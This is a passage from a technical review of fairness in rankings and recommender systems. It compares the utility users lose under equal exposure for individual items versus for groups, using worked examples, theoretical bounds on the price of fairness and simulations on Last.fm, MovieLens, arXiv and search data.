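4. Swapping A2 with B2, and A3 with B3, moves 0.144 at a gap of 0.25.
5. Swapping A1 with B1 would move 0.532 at a gap of 0.30. Only 0.194 is still needed, so the website makes this swap in 36% of its lists.

The loss is 0.152, or 4.4% of 3.443. We can check that no other lottery does better by adding a bonus of 0.30 to the score of every candidate in B. A1 and B1 then tie, and sorting by the new scores produces exactly the website's lists. Those lists therefore maximise utility plus the bonuses. The total bonus is the same for every lottery that satisfies the group rule, so the website's choice also has the highest utility among them.

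Under this rule the website always ranks A3 last, behind B3, although A3's relevance is 0.70 and B3's is 0.45. The group rule requires only that A's average exposure come down, and taking exposure from A's less relevant members does that with the least loss to users. Singh and Joachims notice something similar in their merit-proportional example, where exposure within the male group still falls as steeply as the drop between men and women that they had considered unfair.

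Users lose less under the merit-proportional rules because group A keeps more exposure. A's average relevance is 1.5 times B's, so its exposure must also be 1.5 times B's. Only 0.214 of exposure has to move from A to B, which takes the first two swaps and about a quarter of the third. For individuals, each candidate's exposure is 1.192 times their relevance. Users lose 4.4% under the rule for clicks between groups. The individual version of that rule is the same as equal exposure, and users lose 7.7%.

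### Relevance differences within groups

Singh and Joachims' job-seeker example has six applicants who are almost equally relevant. The paper's text lists their relevances as 0.81 down to 0.76, but the utilities it reports, 3.8193 for the sorted list and 3.8031 under equal group exposure, match 0.82 down to 0.77. With those values, equal group exposure lowers utility by 0.42% and equality for individuals lowers it by 0.76%. One optimal lottery under equal group exposure alternates men and women in every list, with a man first in half the lists and a woman first in the other half.

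Singh and Joachims then lower the women's relevances to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The same lottery remains optimal because equal exposure does not depend on relevance, but about half the applicants an employer sees are now nearly irrelevant. The group rule reduces utility by 21.4% and the individual rule by 21.9%. Both losses are much larger than before, but the gap between them has hardly changed.

A little algebra shows why. Write each candidate's relevance as the group's average plus a personal deviation d_j. Utility then splits into two parts:

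U = Σ_g R_g × (total exposure of group g) + Σ_j d_j × e_j

When the groups have equal average exposure, the first part is fixed at the utility of giving everyone the same exposure. The second part is the utility the website gains by favouring the more relevant members of each group, and equality for individuals reduces it to zero. Going from group equality to individual equality therefore lowers utility by the largest value the second part can take, which depends only on differences in relevance within groups.

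In both versions of the job-seeker example, the men differ from one another by steps of 0.01, as do the women, and the extra loss is 0.0128. This loss is a slightly larger share of utility in the second version only because total utility is smaller there. In the first six-candidate example, the differences within groups are much larger, and the extra loss is 0.113, or 3.3% of utility.

If the members of each group are equally relevant, the extra loss disappears. For example, if everyone in group A has relevance 0.80 and everyone in group B has relevance 0.533, the group averages are unchanged, and equal exposure causes a 5.5% loss under either rule.

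How the website draws the groups matters just as much. Suppose it instead splits the original six candidates into one group with relevances of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.45 and another with 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The sorted list already gives these groups similar exposure, so users lose only 0.4% under the group rule. They still lose 7.7% under equality for individuals, which doesn't depend on group boundaries.

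Dividing groups more finely can increase the loss to users but never reduce it, by the same subset argument. If the website splits A into the 0.90 candidate and the other two, and B into the 0.45 candidate and the other two, users lose 6.5% when the four groups get equal average exposure, compared with 4.4% for two groups and 7.7% for six individuals. As a website adds protected attributes, the loss therefore moves towards that of individual equality.

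### Partial equality

Most websites would tolerate some inequality, so the comparison has to hold at every level of tolerance, not only at zero. This requires measuring inequality between groups on the same scale as inequality between individuals. The usual way is to assign everyone their group's average and then calculate the index as before. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) does this for classifiers.

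Averaging of this kind never raises an index that respects transfers, meaning one that never goes up when some exposure or utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, by no more than the gap between them. The standard deviation, the Gini index, the Atkinson index and the generalised entropy indices all have this property. Under the equal group rule, for example, A1, A2 and A3 in group A have exposures of 1.249, 0.621 and 0.514. Moving 0.173 from A1 to A2 and 0.281 from A1 to A3 leaves all three with 0.795, the group's average. Transfers like these can bring everyone in any group to the group's average without raising the index.

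Inequality between groups is therefore never greater than inequality between individuals. Any ranking that keeps individual inequality below a cap also keeps group inequality below it, so the trade-off curve for individuals lies on or below the curve for groups at every level of inequality. The transfer argument also covers the Gini index, which the division of the generalised entropy indices into two parts does not.

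For the six candidates, with the standard deviation of exposure as the index, the prices are as follows.

| Tolerated standard deviation | Price when the cap applies to groups | Price when the cap applies to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 2.4% |

The sorted list has a standard deviation of 0.23 between groups and 0.32 between individuals. It therefore meets a cap of 0.25 between groups, but the same cap between individuals would force some less relevant candidates up the list.

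Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Query*, prove a related result for departures from merit. They compare the attention each individual accumulates over a series of rankings with the relevance that individual accumulates. Individual unfairness is the largest discrepancy for any individual, and group unfairness is the largest discrepancy for any group, averaged over its members. For a class of distance measures, group unfairness never exceeds individual unfairness. In the simplest case, the distance is the gap between average attention and average relevance. A group's gap is then the average of its members' gaps, with surpluses offsetting shortfalls, so it cannot be larger than the largest member's gap.

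The theorem sets an upper limit on group unfairness that falls to zero as individual unfairness does. Until then, group unfairness can rise towards the limit even as the limit falls, so Balagopalan and colleagues go further than the theorem when they conclude that improving individual fairness does not harm group fairness. In their experiment on artificial data, with 200 individuals and 16 searches, reordering the lists to reduce the largest individual gap cut it by 62% but increased the largest group gap by 36%. On Wikipedia articles and on doctors' profiles, the same method reduced both kinds of gap by half or more.

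Speicher and colleagues found that methods for making classifiers fair between groups can increase inequality within groups by enough to raise overall inequality. In a ranking for a single search, however, changing the sorted list cannot make exposure more unequal, because every fixed order assigns the same set of exposure weights and a lottery among orders can only even them out.

When exposure is added up over users with different tastes, making it equal between groups can make it less equal between individual items. Suppose 30 users each see one item. Three items in group A are shown to four users each, and three in group B to six users each. To equalise the groups, the website has to switch three users from B to A. If the three users who mind least all switch from the same item in B to the same item in A, the exposures become 7, 4 and 4 in A and 3, 6 and 6 in B. The group averages are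 now equal, but the standard deviation between individual items has risen from 1 to 1.41.

### Why the last steps cost the most

In the six-candidate example, the website used the swap with a relevance gap of 0.10 first and the one with a gap of 0.30 last. Halving the difference between the group averages reduced utility by 1.6%, and removing the other half reduced it by a further 2.8%.

The same pattern appears whenever the index is convex, which means that the inequality of a blend of two sets of outcomes is never higher than the average of their inequalities. If the website uses the lotteries at two points on a trade-off curve half the time each, its utility is exactly halfway between theirs, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and its inequality is at most halfway between theirs. The best lottery at the midpoint level of inequality must give at least as much utility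 as this mixture, so the curve never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. Each further cut in inequality therefore lowers utility by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size.

"At least as much" includes the case where each equal step toward equality adds the same amount to users' loss. With only two applicants, the website has only one swap to make, and the curve is a straight line. For the six candidates, lowering the individual cap from 0.2 to 0.1 adds about 2.6 percentage points to users' loss, and so does lowering it from 0.1 to 0.

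The argument requires lotteries over rankings or a long series of lists, because a website that shows everyone one fixed order cannot mix two orders. Inequality indices that divide by the average, such as the Gini, cause no trouble for exposure, because total exposure is constant. Total user utility can vary, and then such an index need not be convex. The trade-off curve for equality among users may therefore lack its usual bend, but the curve for individuals still lies on or below the curve for groups.

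### Where the claim stops

The subset argument applies only when the individual and group rules use the same standard, so it doesn't cover merit-proportional exposure for individuals compared with equal exposure for groups. In the six-candidate example, the individual rule reduces user utility by 2.9%, less than the 4.4% reduction under the group rule. Merit-proportional exposure gives group A 1.5 times as much exposure as group B, which breaks the equal group rule, so neither set of rankings contains the other. Anyone comparing published utility losses for individual and group rules therefore needs to check that both use the same standard.

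Some merit-proportional targets are impossible to meet, which can also reverse the order of the costs. Singh and Joachims point out that a merit-proportional group rule can be met only if the ratio of the groups' average relevances lies within the range of exposure ratios that rankings can produce. With two groups of three, one group can get at most 1.82 times the exposure of the other, by taking the top three places in every list. In the job-seeker example with nearly irrelevant women, the men's average relevance is about 40 times the women's, and no ranking can produce that ratio of exposure. Singh and Joachims suggest widening the range by adding more candidates from outside the less relevant group.

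The individual target is impossible whenever the group target is, and it can be impossible even when the group target is achievable. A website then needs a milder target, such as the blend with equal exposure that Kletti and colleagues use. Meeting the blended target no longer guarantees that the original group rule is met, and users can lose much less under it.

For example, let group A have relevances of 1.00, 0.05 and 0.05, and let all three candidates in B have 0.25. Strict proportionality would require an exposure of 2.58 for A's first candidate, but the top position provides only 1.44. The blended rule puts this candidate first in every list and lowers utility for users by 0.3%. The group rule can be met without modification, and it requires A to have 1.47 times B's exposure, in proportion to average relevance. Since A's first candidate is already at the top, the website can comply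 only by ranking A's two nearly irrelevant candidates above members of B. This lowers utility by 3.1%, about ten times as much as the individual rule does.

A group rule that uses sums instead of averages also causes problems. Equal exposure for individuals gives a group of four twice the total of a group of two, so it breaks a rule that demands equal totals. In the six-candidate example, no ranking could satisfy such a rule, because two candidates would need half of all the exposure and the top two positions provide only 49%. Equality for individuals would still be possible, with a 7.7% loss to users. Mai and colleagues set their targets for group totals, which causes no problem as long as the targets grow with group size.

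Group size also affects measurement. Speicher and colleagues observe that many measures of unfairness between groups don't account for how large the groups are. Suppose one group is a single person with an outcome of 8, and the other is nine people with 2 each. The standard deviation over all ten people is 1.8, but the standard deviation of the two group averages, counted equally, is 3. Inequality between groups then appears greater than inequality between individuals, and the argument about partial equality fails. The weights given to the groups make no difference when equality is exact.

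The claim also applies to the best rankings under each rule, as judged by the website's own relevance scores. If an approximate algorithm finds a nearly optimal ranking under the individual rule but a poor one under the group rule, the measured loss of utility can be larger under the group rule. Errors in the scores can likewise make the loss that users actually experience larger under the group rule. For instance, if the website underrates group B, moving its members up may reduce users' utility less than the scores imply, or even increase it.

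Do and colleagues extend their welfare function from individuals to groups, and several of these conditions apply to their version. They define a group's utility as the sum of its members' utilities, allow groups to overlap, and use these sums in the same function in place of individual utilities. The algorithm still works, and its rankings are Lorenz-efficient for the groups. However, a small group has a small sum even if each member does well, so a function that favours worse-off groups will tend to favour small ones. The averaging argument also does not apply when groups overlap, because a person in several groups has no single group average. Do and colleagues warn that their extension ignores fairness within groups, and they leave open how to combine it with fairness between groups.

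## Theory: what makes the cost large or small

Users lose at least as much from equality between individuals as from equality between groups, but either loss can be tiny or enormous. Its size depends on how many individuals or groups a rule makes equal and, in rankings, on whether users want the same items.

### Ceilings that rise with the number of parties

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the price of fairness in 2011 and studied how high it can go when n parties share a resource under two kinds of fair division. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the parties' utilities, like the welfare function of Do and colleagues at α = 0. Switching from this division to any other changes the parties' utilities by percentages that add up to zero or less. Max-min fairness is closer to strict equality. It gives priority to the worst-off party, as the same welfare function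 does as α goes to minus infinity.

Suppose every party could reach the same maximum utility if it had first call on the resource. The price of fairness is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness.

Cao and colleagues found that when the parties' maximum utilities may differ, the highest price is 1 − 1/n under both kinds of fairness (last column of the table).

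| Parties | Proportional fairness, equal maxima | Max-min fairness, equal maxima | Either, unequal maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 93.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

To see how a loss can get this large, suppose 100 parties share a budget of 100 units, and each party's utility rises in proportion to its share until it reaches a maximum of 1. Fifty parties need 1 unit each to reach the maximum, and the other fifty need 100 units each. The highest possible total utility is 50.5, reached by giving 1 unit to each party in the first group and the remaining 50 units to the second. Max-min fairness instead gives all 100 parties the same utility, about 0.02. The total falls to 1.98, a loss of 96%, because nearly the whole budget goes to parties that gain little from each unit.

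Proportional fairness loses nothing in this case. It gives each party 1 unit, which is all that the parties with the smallest needs can use. Its own worst case has ten parties who need 10 units each and 90 who need 100 each. The best total is 10, but giving each party 1 unit produces only 1.9, a loss of 81%.

For two parties under proportional fairness, Cao and colleagues lowered the upper bound on the cost from 8.6% to 6.7% and proved that the cost reaches 6.7% in some problem. The older formula for the bound is exact when n, the number of parties, is a square number, such as 100. The max-min formula is exact for every n if all parties have the same maximum utility.

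Unequal maxima make a large difference to the loss when there are few parties. Suppose one party would get a utility of 100 from the whole budget and another would get 1. Max-min fairness, as Cao and colleagues define it, compares each party with its own maximum, so it splits the budget in half, and the total utility is 50.5 instead of 100. Requiring the same absolute utility would raise the loss to 98%, because neither party could have more than 0.99. For nine parties under proportional fairness, the ceiling on the loss rises from 44% to 89% as one party's maximum becomes far larger than the others'.

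### Groups as the parties

If a rule treats groups as the parties, n is the number of groups, however many people belong to them. The max-min ceiling is 99.6% with 1,000 users as the parties, but 11% with two groups that have equal maxima.

The size of this difference on a website depends on how the website draws the groups. If each of two groups contains half of the fifty cheap parties and half of the fifty expensive ones from the earlier example, the allocation with the highest total can give both groups 25.25. Equality between groups then costs nothing, although equality between individuals still costs 96%. If one group contains all the cheap parties and the other all the expensive ones, equal group averages also cost 96%. The 11% ceiling does not apply in that case because the groups have unequal maxima (50 and 1). Giving each group the same fraction of its own maximum would cost 33%,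 within the 50% ceiling for two parties with unequal maxima.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, apply proportional fairness to groups. They study systems that learn by trial and error, such as a clinical trial that adjusts doses of the blood thinner warfarin as results come in, or a search engine that tries out advertisements. These systems have to give some people options that turn out to be worse. Suppose groups A and B can both receive a poor treatment. Each group also has a better treatment that only it can receive, and B's is better than A's. Testing the poor treatment on A sacrifices less, so the policy with the smallest total loss tests it only on A, and B benefits from the results without bearing any of the loss.

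Sharing data reduces the total loss compared with each group learning alone. Baek and Farias show that proportional fairness achieves at least a certain share of the largest possible reduction, and that with G groups this guaranteed share shrinks only in proportion to 1/√G. The formula of Bertsimas and colleagues shrinks at the same rate, since (2√n − 1)/n is close to 2/√n when n is large. The guarantee does not depend on the number of patients. In a test on warfarin data, with patients grouped by race and age, the fair policy balanced the gains across groups with a small increase in the total loss.

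### What the ceilings leave out

The 96% loss is a worst case. It occurs only if half the parties take a hundred times as many resources to serve as the other half, and the formulas give no reason to expect that on a real website. If the division with the highest total is already equal, equality causes no loss, however many parties there are.

The ceilings apply to equality among users, on dating sites, and in a marketplace that adds up its sellers' earnings. They do not apply to equal exposure for job applicants, where the total counts the employers' utility. If a website shows each employer one of two applicants, and only one of the two is relevant, equal exposure halves the employers' utility. That 50% loss is far above the 6.7% and 11% ceilings for two parties.

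The loss from equal exposure also has an upper limit, which depends on the position weights. A website can always equalize exposure by ranking all items at random, which gives each item the average weight. Users therefore keep at least a fraction of their utility equal to the average weight divided by the top weight. For six applicants and the usual logarithmic weights, this fraction is 0.55, so the loss cannot exceed 45%. For lists of ten drawn from 1,000 items, the loss can reach 99.5%, but only if all users want the same item and no others.

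### Rules that destroy utility

Do and colleagues constructed small recommendation problems in which common fairness rules are unusually harmful. One of these problems gives the five-sixths limit for merit-proportional exposure. In a version of it with 11 users and 11 items, a website shows each user one item. Ten users each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them, and value the eleventh item at 0.5. The last user values the eleventh item at 1 and wants no other.

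If everyone sees their favourite, total utility is 11, the highest possible, and every item appears exactly once, so equal exposure for individual items doesn't reduce utility. If exposure must instead be proportional to merit, the eleventh item is due 6/16 of it, because its total relevance is 6 and each of the other ten items has 1. To provide this, the website has to show the eleventh item to each of the first ten users 31% of the time. This lowers total utility by 14% and makes exposure less equal. As the numbers of users and items grow, the loss approaches one sixth.

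For the six candidates, where one set of relevance scores applied to every employer, users lost less under merit-proportional exposure than under the other rule. Here they lose more under it, because adding up relevance over users favours an item that many people find tolerable, even when nearly all of them would prefer something else. Users again lose less under the group version than under the individual one. If the eleventh item and five others form one group and the remaining five form another, users lose 7% under merit-proportional exposure between the groups.

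The second construction applies a requirement of strictly equal utility to a reciprocal problem, such as a dating site. The site shows each of five people one profile. A can match with B or C, who can match only with A, while D and E can match only with each other. A person's utility again counts matches both in the list they receive and in the lists where they appear. In the best arrangement, A sees B half the time and C half the time, B and C see A, and D and E see each other. A then has a utility of 3, B and C have 1.5 each, and D and E have 2 each.

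Every match for B or C is also a match for A, so A's utility is always the sum of theirs. The three can be equal only at zero, and D and E must then have zero too. The site would have to show everybody people they cannot match with, and the price of fairness would be 100%. But A, B and C average 2, and so do D and E, so the price of fairness between these two groups is zero. If the groups are instead A alone and the other four people, the price of equal averages is 33%. In a simulation on Twitter follower data, Do and colleagues saw a milder form of this levelling down near strict equality.

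Equalising exposure instead of utility can reduce total utility nearly as much on such a site. Do and colleagues also describe a site where one popular person is the only possible match for everybody else. With n people, the best total utility is 2n. If everyone must appear equally often, the total is 4, however large n is, so 100 people lose 98% of their total utility. With merit-proportional exposure, they would lose 49%. They would also lose 49% with equal average exposure between two groups of fifty, because the popular person could still receive all of one group's exposure.

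### How diverse tastes lower the price

Users lost nothing from equal exposure with 11 different favourites, but nearly everything when 99 people wanted the same match. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) proves a theorem about this contrast and tests it on real data.

In their model, a website shows each user one item, drawn at random with probabilities that it sets for that user. When user i sees item j, both gain w_ij, which could be the chance of a click or a purchase. Greenwood and colleagues divide each user's expected gain by the gain from that user's favourite item. They divide each item's expected gain by what the item would get if every user saw it. The fairness requirement then works in three steps:

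1. Find the highest level that the worst-off item can reach when users' interests are ignored.
2. Require every item to reach at least a fraction γ of that level.
3. Among the rankings that comply, choose the one that is best for the worst-served user.

The requirement is individual-level because it protects every item. At γ = 0 it has no effect, and every user sees their favourite. The price of fairness here is the share of utility that the worst-served user loses when γ rises to 1, whereas elsewhere it is the loss in total utility. No user loses a larger share than the worst-served one, so total utility cannot fall by a larger share either.

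Greenwood and colleagues begin with two items, where each user gets a utility of 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other. If half the users prefer each item, showing everyone their favourite is also the fairest outcome for the items, so users lose nothing. If all users prefer the same item, strict fairness means showing each item half the time, and every user loses 44% of their utility. With an 80–20 split, some of the majority have to see the item they like less. The majority lose 19% on average, and total utility falls by 16%.

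The theorem extends this pattern to any number of items when the population has two types of users with exactly opposite preferences. The price falls steadily as the split between the types approaches half and half. This is partly because the website can send most items to only one type. Greenwood and colleagues show that with K types of users, some optimal solution sends at most K − 1 items to more than one type.

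Greenwood and colleagues call this effect "free fairness", but diverse tastes do not always eliminate users' loss, because they help an item only if some users want it. Suppose one type of user values three items at 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other type values them in the reverse order. The middle item is nobody's favourite, yet strict fairness requires the website to show it 48% of the time. If users are split evenly between the two types, they lose 24%, compared with 47% if everyone had the same tastes.

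Greenwood and colleagues also assume that an item gains exactly what the user gains. They expect the cost to be higher, possibly without limit, when their gains diverge.

### A test on scientific papers

To test the theorem, Greenwood and colleagues built a recommender for arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication. The items were 14,307 computer science papers from 2020, and the users were 20,512 authors who had posted papers both that year and earlier. The recommender compared the wording of each new paper with that of each user's earlier papers and took the highest similarity as the new paper's utility to that user. Users were more likely to later cite papers with higher scores, which suggests the scores reflect real interest, although they explained only a small part of the variation in citations.

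Without a fairness requirement, an average of more than 47% of papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any user, even when there were as many users as papers.

Greenwood and colleagues drew 500 authors and 200 papers at random to form a diverse population. For a homogeneous one, they grouped all the authors into 41 clusters with similar interests and used one cluster at a time, with 200 random papers. The clusters had about 500 authors on average. They computed the trade-off at 50 values of γ between 0 and 1 and averaged over ten runs.

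The requirement made the worst-served user lose more utility in the homogeneous clusters, as the theorem predicts. For the random populations, the loss stayed fairly low up to γ = 0.9, when every paper was guaranteed 90% of the best level that the worst-off paper could reach. It then rose steeply as γ approached 1. Trade-off curves for total utility have the same shape. Diverse preferences also reduced the trade-off when Greenwood and colleagues repeated the test with other measures of individual fairness.

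The test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Each user saw only one paper, the test used similar wording as a proxy for usefulness, and the results from a sample of 500 might not hold on a website with millions of users.

Greenwood and colleagues conclude that a website should apply an item requirement to all its users together rather than to each submarket separately. The six-candidate example shows the disadvantage of a narrower rule, which equalises exposure within a single search. Every employer in that search has the same relevance scores, so none is especially interested in the lower-ranked candidates. A rule that adds up exposure over many different searches can give candidates more exposure in the searches they match well. This can reduce users' losses under group rules as well as individual ones. If users' favourites already spread exposure evenly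 over all items, neither kind of rule makes users worse off.

### Users with poorly estimated preferences

A website can exploit diverse tastes only if it knows them. For a new user, it may have to assume the average preferences of everyone else. Averaging people who love an item with people who dislike it produces a middling estimate, so showing popular items to the new user appears less valuable than showing them to somebody with known tastes. Under a strict item requirement, the website therefore tends to show new users the items that nobody wants.

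Suppose one type of user values three items at 1, 0.01 and almost nothing, a second type values them in the reverse order, and a fifth of all users are new. The website estimates that a new user would get about 0.5 from either the first or the third item. To bring the middle item up to the required level while taking as little as possible from the other two, it always shows new users the middle item. They get 1% of what their favourite would give them. With accurate estimates of their tastes, the website would have shown them the middle item only about half the time, and they would have got about 50%.

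Greenwood and colleagues measure the share of utility that the worst-served user loses because the website works from estimates instead of true preferences. In their model, the website can keep this loss to half or less when there is no item requirement. They proved that with a strict requirement, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%. This can happen even when the website tries to protect its worst-served user, because it relies on the same wrong estimates to do so.

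Some earlier algorithms are designed to recommend less popular items to users with weak preferences. Greenwood and colleagues cite a warning that this gives users a reason to pretend their tastes are more rigid than they are.

The worst case did not occur in the arXiv data. Greenwood and colleagues treated a random tenth of the 500 authors as new and gave them the average scores of the rest. These authors already got poor recommendations without an item fairness requirement, and adding a strict one hardly made them worse off. When the recommender used the same authors' real scores, the requirement lowered their utility substantially. The gap between the two sets of results was therefore smaller with the requirement than without it.

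## Simulations on recorded data: equal exposure for items

Theory shows which of the two requirements causes users the larger loss, but not how large that loss is. For 1,900 listeners who each see 40 of 2,500 artists, the general upper bound on the loss from equal exposure is 99.6%, which is too high to be useful. The actual loss depends on who likes what, so researchers have studied it using records of what people played, rated or searched for.

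### How the simulations work

Most of these studies share one design. Do and colleagues applied it to listening records from Last.fm, which cover about 1,900 users and 19,000 artists:

1. They kept the 2,500 most popular artists and took logarithms of the play counts, so that a fan's thousandth play adds much less than the first few.
2. They fitted a matrix factorisation model to 70% of the counts and used the rest to tune and test it. Such a model describes each user and each artist by a short list of numbers, and it predicts a user's interest in an artist by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the products.
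3. They let the model fill in all 4.75 million pairs of user and artist, set negative predictions to zero, and from then on treated the predictions as the users' true preferences.
4. They built lists of 40 artists for every user by maximising an objective that rewards both user utility and equal exposure, and repeated this for many different weights on equality.
5. For each weight they recorded total user utility and the inequality of exposure.

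The third step separates the ranking method from errors in the preference estimates, so any difference in results between two methods must come from the methods themselves. It also means no listener sees the lists. "User utility" here is predicted interest times position weight.

The lists have 76,000 places in total, or about 30 per artist, so full equality requires each artist to reach roughly 1.6% of users. Users lose little if every artist has about thirty listeners who like that artist nearly as much as the one they would otherwise be shown. Keeping only the 2,500 most popular artists makes this more likely. If the simulation included all 19,000 artists, equality would give 87% of the exposure to artists outside the top 2,500, and users would probably lose a good deal more.

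### Equality between single artists and films

Do and colleagues compared four methods on the Last.fm data. The first was their own welfare function. The second and third subtracted a penalty from total user utility, one for unequal exposure and the other for exposure that wasn't proportional to merit. The fourth was FairRec, an earlier algorithm by Patro and colleagues, which guarantees every artist a minimum exposure and also tries to ensure that no user would prefer another user's list. The minimum is a chosen fraction of the average exposure. If the fraction is one, all artists get equal exposure, because none can be above the average if none is below it.

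When inequality is high, all four methods give users the same total utility. Their results start to differ when the Gini index falls to about 0.5, the value it would have if half the artists shared all the exposure equally and the other half got none. Below that level, the welfare function does best when inequality is measured by the Gini index, and the equal-exposure penalty does best when it is measured by the standard deviation.

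Do and colleagues publish these results as curves, which show that the choice of method matters when the target Gini index is below about 0.5. The paper does not give a percentage for what Last.fm users lose near full equality.

Unlike the rest, the merit-proportional penalty never reached equal exposure, however heavily Do and colleagues weighted it, because its target is exposure in proportion to merit and the artists differ in average appeal. At one setting it was a bad choice, because the welfare function produced a ranking whose generalised Lorenz curves lay above the penalty's for both users and artists. The defect that Do and colleagues had proved for invented problems therefore also occurs in real listening data.

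They repeated the exercise on a larger Last.fm sample, with 15,000 users and 15,000 artists, and on film ratings from the research website MovieLens. For MovieLens, they counted missing ratings and ratings below 3 as zero interest. The patterns were the same as before, and stronger on MovieLens. Item equality combined with strong protection for the worst-served users (α₁ = −2 in the welfare function) gave those users much better lists than the equal-exposure penalty did, but total utility fell very quickly.

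The measured loss also depends on how well the algorithm optimizes. Any algorithm's curve lies on or below the true trade-off curve, so a simulation can overstate the loss from equality but not understate it, as long as the predicted preferences are right. Do and Usunier ran two versions of the Frank–Wolfe method on the same Last.fm data with the same objective, which combined total user utility with the Gini index of exposure. The simpler version, which skips the smoothing step, stalled clearly short of the best result, though on MovieLens it reached the best result more slowly. A researcher who had tried only the simpler version on Last.fm would have attributed to equality some loss that the algorithm caused.

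In the earliest experiment of this kind, Biega and colleagues fixed users' loss of utility in advance, rather than measuring it at a given level of inequality. They required every ranking to keep a set fraction of its best possible quality, then reordered the results to bring each item's accumulated attention as close as possible to its accumulated relevance. They tested this on Airbnb listings and some artificial data. They found that attention could be very unequal relative to relevance, and that their method reduced this inequality while keeping ranking quality high.

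That was encouraging, but it applies to exposure proportional to merit, with a minimum ranking quality. Fully equal exposure could reduce quality far more. Their method also picks the rankings one at a time. Do and colleagues object that such heuristics don't guarantee anything about the trade-off they reach, so the Airbnb results may again overstate how much quality must be lost to achieve fairness.

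### Equality between groups

The most exact results for equality between groups come from search engines. Mai and colleagues, whose geometric method is described above, traced trade-off curves for 183 queries from an academic search collection and 861 from a web search collection. They grouped papers by features such as year or number of citations, and web pages by a quality score. For comparison, they ran a simple controller that adds a bonus to the scores of groups that have fallen behind in exposure. On the academic queries, the controller kept 99.5% of the best possible NDCG and reduced normalised unfairness to 0.13. On the web queries, it kept only 94%, and unfairness was still 0.93.

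In the second result, users lost 6% and the groups gained almost nothing, so a single algorithm's results are not a reliable measure of what users must give up for fairness. Mai and colleagues suggest that the controller struggled to find a suitable order in the time available because the lists were longer and many relevance scores were tied. The ties also affect the true trade-off curve. Human judges had graded the web pages from 0 to 4, and users lose nothing when two pages with the same grade are swapped, so they appear to lose less from fairness than they would with finer grades.

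Search results also differ from listening data in a more basic way, because the requirement applies to each search query separately. In an example constructed by Do and colleagues, each of 11 users has a different favourite item, worth 1, and values the other ten at 0.1, and the website shows each user one item. If exposure only has to be equal over all users together, no utility is lost, since everyone can see their favourite. If each user's own recommendations must give all 11 items equal exposure, total utility falls by 82%, and no item gains any exposure overall. The utility lost under a query-by-query rule is therefore not a reliable estimate of the loss under a rule that adds up exposure over the whole website.

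Rio, Soare and Amer-Yahia (2025), in *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation*, add up exposure over users. They study websites that offer items in bundles, such as six films for a weekend, and they require each group of producers to get a target share of all the places. They use film ratings from MovieLens, with films grouped as more or less popular; restaurant reviews from Yelp, with restaurants in three tiers of popularity; and phone accessories from Amazon, grouped by four countries of origin. Their measure of a bundle's quality gives relevance twice the weight of compatibility, meaning how well the items go together.

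One bundle in the paper shows how the group rule affects a single user. Without the rule, the user gets six films with an average relevance of 0.90 and a compatibility of 0.92. The rule replaces *Hamlet* and *Good Will Hunting* with two films that have fewer votes, *A Time to Kill* and the short film *Some Folks Call It a Sling Blade*. Relevance drops to 0.88 and compatibility to 0.84, which lowers the bundle's quality by 4.4%. Two thirds of that loss comes from compatibility. User utility measures only relevance, which drops by about 2%.

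This is only one bundle, but it illustrates why group rules can be mild. The bundle had to include two less popular films, and the website could choose the two that suited this user best. Under a rule for individual films, it could not keep choosing this way. If each of the 943 MovieLens users got one bundle of six, all 1,681 films would have to appear three or four times each, including those that hardly anybody likes.

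In Rio and colleagues' experiments, more fairness meant lower quality with all three of their main methods. They acknowledge this in their discussion of the results, though their abstract says they achieve fairness "without compromising bundle quality". On the Amazon data, their exact method found no valid bundles once they required every group to get more than 80% of its target. The bundles also had to avoid too many items of one type, and the method chose only from a short list of the items most relevant to each user, so too few candidates were left to meet all the requirements.

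Usunier and colleagues report the lowest price of all, for a rule of a different kind. Audits of job advertising had suggested that platforms may show the same advertisement to men and women in different proportions. Usunier and colleagues therefore ask that every item get the same average exposure in each group of users. With v_js for the average exposure of item j among the users in group s, v̄_j for its average over the groups, and m for the number of items, the penalty is

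(1/m) Σ_j √[ Σ_s (v_js − v̄_j)² ]

They tested it on the larger Last.fm sample, using the gender that users had given (about 10,000 men, 3,600 women and 1,400 others). They write that near-perfect balance was possible with very little loss of user utility.

It is hard to tell how near to perfect this is. They define near-perfect as a penalty of at most 0.001, but with 15,000 artists and lists of 40, the formula as printed cannot exceed about 0.0018 even if the three groups never see the same artist, so 0.001 would be more than half the maximum. It seems more likely that they plotted the sum over artists instead of the average, which would make the maximum about 27 and put 0.001 close to zero.

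It would make sense for users to lose little, even though the rule imposes two equations for each of 15,000 artists. The rule only requires the website to show each artist to equal shares of men and women. The website can still choose the men and women who like that artist most, and popular artists can stay popular because the rule does not limit an artist's total exposure. Suppose one man and one woman like only artist A, and another man and woman like only artist B. The website can show everyone their favourite, and each artist then reaches half the men and half the women.

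If the same rule applied to individual users, every artist would need equal exposure to every user. Everyone would then have to get the same recommendations, and the four listeners would lose half their utility. The difference in utility between the group and individual versions here equals everything the listeners gain from personalisation.

### Both levels in one experiment

The studies so far differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, as the table shows.

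| Work | Data | Who is made equal | Standard | Measure of inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues | Last.fm, MovieLens | single artists or films | equal or merit-proportional exposure | Gini index, standard deviation |
| Biega and colleagues | Airbnb, artificial data | single listings | attention in proportion to relevance | summed gaps between attention and relevance |
| Mai and colleagues | academic and web search | groups of documents | target exposure for each group | straight-line distance from target |
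| Rio and colleagues | MovieLens, Yelp, Amazon | groups of producers | target share of places | largest relative shortfall |
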